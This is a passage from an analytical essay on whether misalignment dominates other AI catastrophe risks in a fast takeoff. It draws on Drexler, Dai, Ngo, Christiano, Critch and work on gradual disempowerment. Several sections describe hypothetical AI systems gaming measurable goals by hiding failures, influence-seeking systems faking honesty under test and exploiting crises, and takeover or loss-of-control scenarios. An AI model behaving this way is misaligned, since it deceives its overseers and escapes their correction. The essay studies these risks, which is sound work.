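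If people direct the services, premises 2 and 3 both fail, and premise 4 has no open-ended goal to apply to. Half of premise 5 still holds, since governments have no time to adjust. The people in charge could do in a month work that used to take thousands of specialists, some of whom would have refused. Misuse is therefore probably the largest danger. Structural risk is also large, because every developer still has rivals and can still go faster by checking less.

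| Organisation | Premises 2 and 3 | Misalignment | Misuse | Accident | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified agent | Both hold | Largest danger | Small, unless the agent obeys its makers | Small by comparison | Mostly the race to build it |
| Many copies of one model | 2 holds; 3 depends on what the copies share | Anywhere from moderate to largest | Moderate | Large | Moderate |
| Services under an open-ended planner | Both hold for the group | Large, less if people inspect the plans | Large | Moderate | Large if rival planners compete |
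| Services under people | Both fail | Small, unless the services produce an agent | Probably largest | Moderate | Large |

The entries are judgements about relative size, which nobody has measured. A developer might also go through several of these arrangements in one takeoff. It could start with people directing services, then hand the job to a planner once a rival catches up, because competition pushes developers toward agents. The few months when people were in charge might then matter less than what the developer did in the last few weeks.

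### Drexler's own list of dangers

In his 2019 report, Drexler wrote that AI services bring "ample risks". He described five, most of which have little to do with misalignment.

Services could help people do harm in unforeseen ways, though they could also help detect and stop those people. Services could also disrupt society without anyone intending harm, because one person's useful service may threaten another person's job, privacy or military security. Both sides may have legitimate interests, so the remedy is political. Finally, services could be seductive. Companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to surround people with comfortable opinions, and Drexler expects enormous scope for systems that please the people they harm. He thinks this may raise unresolvable questions, since the victims welcome the product.

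The other two dangers on his list do involve misalignment. Somebody could use very capable services to build a self-modifying agent, which Drexler says could threaten human existence if its makers didn't direct or constrain it properly. Connected services could also develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He wants researchers to study this using both engineering, to learn how to keep a system stable and transparent, and the theory of agents, to describe what it might become. People may deliberately build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, which he regards as a particularly difficult case.

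The money-maximiser has features of both misuse and misalignment. Its owner makes a reckless choice for selfish reasons, which resembles misuse. But if the system then crashes a power grid to profit from falling share prices, and the owner would have forbidden this, the owner has lost control of it, as in other cases of misalignment. So even when people direct the services, they can ask for a system that turns out to be misaligned.

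Wei Dai thought that Drexler had paid too little attention to human failings, which by his count got three short paragraphs in a report of hundreds of pages. He worried that if the remaining danger is what people choose to do with AI, each developer can say that it is only building a service and that somebody else should worry about those choices. He also thought that AI would make people's judgement less reliable by changing their circumstances faster than they could adapt. Rohin Shah was more hopeful. He suggested that developers could build services that forecast how disruptive a new technology would be, or that look for blind spots in a plan. Dai replied that such a forecaster would have very little data to learn from, and that an AI general enough to manage without the data would already have created many of the disruptive technologies. His reply is strongest for a fast takeoff, because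 the forecaster would arrive at nearly the same time as the technologies it is supposed to forecast.

### Building defences first

Drexler accepts that dangerous agents may eventually appear, but he argues that the world could be ready for them. His argument depends on the difference between being extremely capable and being more capable than everyone else. Bostrom describes "superpowers", such as hacking and strategic planning, that could let an AI take over the world. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. An AI that is brilliant at hacking would therefore not have a hacking superpower if equally brilliant systems had already secured the world's computers.

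Very capable AI services could help prepare defences before the agents arrive. Drexler imagines AI systems competing to design attacks and defences in simulations that deliberately favour the attackers. People would then install the defences that survived, giving them far more resources than they seemed to need. They would also monitor anyone who might be building up dangerous physical capabilities, and intervene where necessary. This plan doesn't require knowing how to give an agent the right goals, because the defences are meant to work whatever its goals are.

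Drexler prefers worldwide monitoring and enforcement to a plan other writers have considered, in which a powerful agent with good values takes control of the world. People don't agree on what good values are and wouldn't trust the machine to act on them. Powerful states that saw the attempt coming might attack first. These are good objections, but worldwide monitoring and enforcement would also give enormous power to whoever ran it, so a defence against misaligned agents could increase the danger from misuse. Drexler recognises that his proposal raises questions about law and political order but leaves most of them open.

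#### Where the time comes from

Dai questioned whether there would be a period of unopposed preparation. Drexler had argued that very capable services *can* exist before dangerous agents, but not that a long gap would separate them. Dai expected somebody to build an agent as soon as the services made it possible, either by connecting several of them or by using them to design one. Drexler had said that agents would offer no compelling value to anyone who already had services. Dai replied that many people would find the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready compelling enough.

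Shah suggested that Drexler would deny that the agent had any such chance, because it wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. Dai answered that in that case the world wouldn't need special defences against agents, since whatever stopped people from misusing services would stop agents too. Shah replied that Drexler had written the part about defences for readers who, like Shah, kept insisting that agents would outperform services.

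Dai's question is harder to answer in a fast takeoff. Suppose somebody can assemble a dangerous agent two months after the necessary services exist. Designing defences takes one month, but replacing vulnerable equipment and negotiating inspections takes another 18, so the world is exposed for 17 months. If all the AI work becomes ten times faster, the agent arrives in about six days and the design takes about three, but the installation and negotiations may still take nearly 18 months, which leaves the world exposed for slightly longer than before. Most of Drexler's preparation consists of institutions adjusting, and they would have too little time for that in a fast takeoff.

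Some defences would be quicker, since a company can repair software without waiting for a treaty. Someone who assembles an agent from publicly available services would also face defenders with the same services and probably far more chips. The agent would win only if attack is much easier than defence, or if integration makes it much better than the services it came from. Dai's objection therefore seriously weakens the idea of a long quiet period, but it doesn't show that the first dangerous agent would defeat everyone else. If the leading developer builds the agent, though, the defenders may not have more chips.

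#### Where researchers should look

Richard Ngo thought that technical researchers should focus on agents even if services came first, though he was less sure of this than of his other claims. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he predicted that unified agents would eventually overtake collections of services, partly because they would work harder at improving themselves. He didn't think the world could rely on global agreements to prevent anyone from building such agents.

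He also argued that it is easier to make a large absolute reduction in a large risk. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes more risk (5 percentage points) than cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths (4.5 points). He concluded that catastrophes from services shouldn't be the main focus unless they are much easier to prevent.

The percentages only illustrate the principle, and the comparison depends on how small the risk from services is. If it were 15% instead of 5%, cutting it by a third would do as much good as cutting the risk from agents by a tenth. Ngo was also advising technical researchers. Much of the work on misuse and structural risk belongs to lawyers, diplomats and security officials, so he could be right about what technical researchers should study even if misalignment isn't the largest danger overall. He also predicted only that agents would eventually overtake services, which could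 happen during the takeoff or years after it.

### Catastrophes that need no single agent

Several writers have described how AI could cause a catastrophe without any one system taking over. The dominance claim ranks misalignment above other dangers, so it matters whether these catastrophes count as misalignment. Misalignment is a necessary part of the cause if the catastrophe would not happen if every AI system did what the people instructing it really wanted. If companies and governments could prevent the catastrophe by making agreements with one another and keeping them, the structure of their competition is a necessary part. Some catastrophes require both causes, so removing either would prevent them.

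#### Bad measures and hidden ambitions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the usual picture of a malicious AI surprising its creators is probably wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two other problems that could arise if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want.

One surviving argument is that AI will be much better at goals people can measure than at goals they can't. A police department can train a system to reduce reported crime, since each attempt produces a number. Reducing actual crime is harder to learn by trial and error. As the system improves, it may suppress complaints and hide its failures because this lowers reported crime more than catching criminals does. Similar systems could make companies look profitable, and advisers could persuade investors that their money is having an effect, even when neither is true. People may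 notice some of these failures and correct the measures, until the systems become too complicated for them to understand. Everyone may never agree at any one time that something has gone wrong.

Most of this wouldn't happen if these systems did what people really wanted. The police, for example, wanted less crime, not fewer reports. It is therefore misalignment by the first question, but competition also contributes. Christiano expects that a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He also admits that in the short run the process looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

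The other problem starts in training, which tries a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these may come from a system that seeks influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well because an AI gains influence by performing well. Many different goals could lead to this behaviour, which makes training more likely to produce it. But training changes a system gradually and might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any version is capable enough to fake it. Christiano doesn't know how often influence-seeking would appear, but finds it very plausible that this would happen by default.

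Once some systems seek influence, testing may make the problem worse, because rewarding systems that seem honest favours the ones best at seeming honest. Influence-seeking systems would behave well while people could still recover from losing them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might make a few automated systems fail, and the disruption would spread to others. At that point many systems would have more to gain from the chaos than from continuing to cooperate.

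This is clearly misalignment, although no single agent causes it. Premise 3 of the numbered argument is true here and premise 2 is false. It also directly challenges anyone who relies on services for safety. Christiano accepts that building a system from understandable parts may help prevent influence-seeking from appearing. If it appears anyway, he thinks a messy world of many interacting systems gives it more opportunities to spread.

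On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated all the work. Even if no employee is especially powerful, together they are much more powerful than humans. Eventually people can't reverse the decision to hire them, because almost everybody doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, doesn't want it reversed.

#### Processes that survive a change of cast

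In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on processes rather than individual systems. The processes he describes tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the wanderer catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

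His main story is about a "production web". Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and companies that let the software make the decisions outcompete those that don't. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster than people can. These companies sell the public excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can persuade a court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise what is happening, they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

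Critch tells the story several times, changing details such as whether software replaces the managers or the engineers first, and whether banks fall behind or automate themselves. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more continues. He therefore thinks correcting or shutting down one AI system, or one company, wouldn't be enough.

One version of Critch's scenario is fast enough to count as a fast takeoff. A company releases software for building automated organisations that bargain and trade. Dozens exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. The organisations give away houses and food, so hardly anyone objects. Early in the second year, some of them begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch takes no position on exactly how fast this could happen, but he suggests that such factories might be more likely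 with many competing agents than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

In another fast scenario, two hostile countries each connect an attack-detection system to automatic retaliation. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The malfunction is fatal only because both countries rely on threats of annihilation. Requiring a person to approve retaliation doesn't help if the system gives that person false information. Apart from the malfunction, both systems do what their owners wanted, so misalignment plays almost no part.

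The production web is harder to classify, and Critch and Christiano disagreed about it in the comments. Christiano thought the story described ordinary misalignment. In his view, an automated chief executive that really served the shareholders would explain to the board that the company was heading for disaster. When food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to secure electricity. Christiano's reading has some support in Critch's own description of the companies' true objectives as opaque results of training for productive business practices.

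Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined a board that starts with frequent meetings with its automated chief executive, then finds that the meetings are slowing the company down. The board orders it to stop checking in. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down together, but no board can afford to do so alone. Small imperfections can then add up: 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. (This assumes that the imperfections compound and that nobody corrects them along the way.)

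They also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep serving people. Christiano thought that a company could compete almost as well while still using its profits as its shareholders wished. Critch agreed that the long-run disadvantage is tiny but expected ruthless competitors to have a real advantage early in a takeoff, when it matters most. Another commenter suggested that aligned AI systems could work out how to cooperate on their owners' behalf. If so, solving alignment would also solve much of the structural problem, though the systems might agree too late if Critch is right about the early advantage.

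Critch also quotes an AI Impacts discussion of a businessman called Bob, who accepts a bargain in which he gets a great business and a misaligned AI gets the future. The bargain requires both Bob's selfishness and the AI's misalignment, so a single label for it leaves out half of the cause.

#### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation through a series of small improvements in AI. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does their work instead, the government can survive without keeping them content, and may find votes easier to ignore.

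Humans could be disempowered even if every AI system obeyed its owner. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* likewise says AI could lead to human disempowerment or extinction even if developers prevent it from seeking power or scheming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and no single defining event. In the pathway it models, AI takes over paid work until people can't afford what they need to survive. Making each AI more obedient wouldn't restore their wages, so the remedy depends largely on how society introduces AI and provides for people.

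By the definitions used here, gradual disempowerment is therefore mainly a structural risk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses broader terms and treats it as similar to loss of control, although Kulveit and his co-authors don't explicitly call it that. AI companies, however, usually discuss loss of control in connection with misaligned models. The same paper describes three mechanisms that Adam Bales distinguished in 2024: AI could exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding the future. Only the first sounds like a hostile takeover, and even then the AI might be acting on someone's behalf.

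People might also lose influence while they still appear to be directing the services. For example, a manager who approves 200 AI recommendations a day is only nominally in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A team whose work reflects human values less well may still win if it works faster and more cheaply. Important work could then drift away from what people value even though a person approves all of it.

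Delegation can also be harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential outcome only if people permanently lose both their influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people remain alive and prosperous. A society that delegates nearly everything but can still replace its AI systems doesn't meet this definition.

| Catastrophe | If every AI did what its users really wanted | If rivals could make binding agreements | Classification |
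|---|---|---|---|
| Systems pursue bad measures | Mostly prevented | Partly prevented | Misalignment, with structural pressure |
| Influence-seeking systems | Prevented | Not prevented by agreements alone | Misalignment |
| Production web | Disputed | Probably prevented | Structural, perhaps with misalignment |
| War between automated defences | Not prevented | Probably prevented | Structural, with an accident as the trigger |
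| Gradual disempowerment | Not prevented | Perhaps prevented | Structural |

Someone could avoid these distinctions by defining "misalignment" as every harmful result of AI that nobody wanted. The dominance claim would then almost certainly be true, because the only alternative left would be deliberate misuse. But it would no longer support the advice people usually draw from it, to concentrate on the goals inside AI systems. Better goals don't stop two countries from threatening each other, or restore the bargaining power that people once had through their labour.

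#### What speed does to these accounts

Most of these catastrophes could happen only after AI has spread through society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups gradual disempowerment with other accounts in which AI improves continuously while people slowly lose influence, and contrasts them with accounts of a sudden takeover. In a fast takeoff, AI might become far more capable than people before most companies had replaced their staff with it.

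Christiano makes a similar point about his own account. The faster the takeoff, the less widely he expects AI to be in use, and the more he expects something like the familiar picture of a sudden takeover. He thinks the basic problems would stay the same but occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. For example, influence-seeking systems could spread through a developer's research programme before most people had used the models.

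Speed therefore weakens the structural accounts that need years of economic change more than it weakens distributed misalignment, which favours the dominance claim. But misuse doesn't need wide deployment either. A few people who control the leading developer's services could try to seize power while everyone else still used last year's models, and the automated defences in Critch's war scenario need only two governments to install them.

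### A threshold for the dominance claim

A simple calculation shows how the pieces fit together. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Let u be the chance that, in a fast takeoff, the leading system acts as one agent. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment is 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The risk from misuse, accident and structural causes combined is 5% with a single agent and 15% without one. Each catastrophe counts only once, under its main cause. In percentage points, the overall risks are then

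misalignment = 30u + 5(1 − u) = 5 + 25u

everything else = 5u + 15(1 − u) = 15 − 10u

Misalignment is the larger risk when 35u is greater than 10, which means when u, the probability of a single agent, is above about 29%. The threshold is below 50% because misalignment leads by 25 points with an agent and trails by only 10 without one. Someone who thinks a single agent is unlikely could therefore still accept the dominance claim.

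If misalignment can be nearly as dangerous without a single agent, perhaps because Christiano is right about influence-seeking systems, its risk in that case might be 15% rather than 5%. With the other numbers unchanged, misalignment becomes 15 + 15u and everything else remains 15 − 10u. The two are equal if u is zero, and misalignment is larger for any u above zero. Whether a fast takeoff implies one agent would then hardly matter to the ranking.

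The reason the 5% went up matters. If somebody has discovered an additional danger, the total risk without an agent rises from 20% to 30%. If somebody has only reclassified Critch's production web from a structural risk to a misalignment risk, the dangers themselves haven't changed, so the total stays at 20% and the other risks fall from 15% to 5%. Misalignment then exceeds the other risks by at least ten points, whatever the value of u.

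The numbers for the single agent matter just as much. The starting figures are based on the assumption that a unified agent would usually have the wrong goal. If developers succeeded more often in giving it the goal they wanted, some of the misalignment risk would become a risk of misuse by whoever controlled it. With 20% for misalignment and 15% for everything else, the threshold rises to about 67%.

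| Assumption | Misalignment, with and without an agent | Other risks, with and without an agent | Misalignment is larger when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30% and 5% | 5% and 15% | u is above about 29% |
| Misalignment is also dangerous without an agent | 30% and 15% | 5% and 15% | u is above zero |
| Structural risks relabelled as misalignment | 30% and 15% | 5% and 5% | Always |
| Agents obey their makers more often | 20% and 5% | 15% and 15% | u is above about 67% |

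A single probability also leaves out intermediate cases. A group of copies with shared habits is partly one agent, and so is a set of services under an open-ended planner. Their risks probably lie between the two columns. Two people could agree about everything such a system would do and still give different values for u.

Misalignment can also be the larger risk without being the only one worth much attention. With the starting figures and u at 30%, misalignment comes to 12.5% and everything else to 12%. The dominance claim is then true, but anyone who worked only on misalignment would ignore nearly half of the danger.
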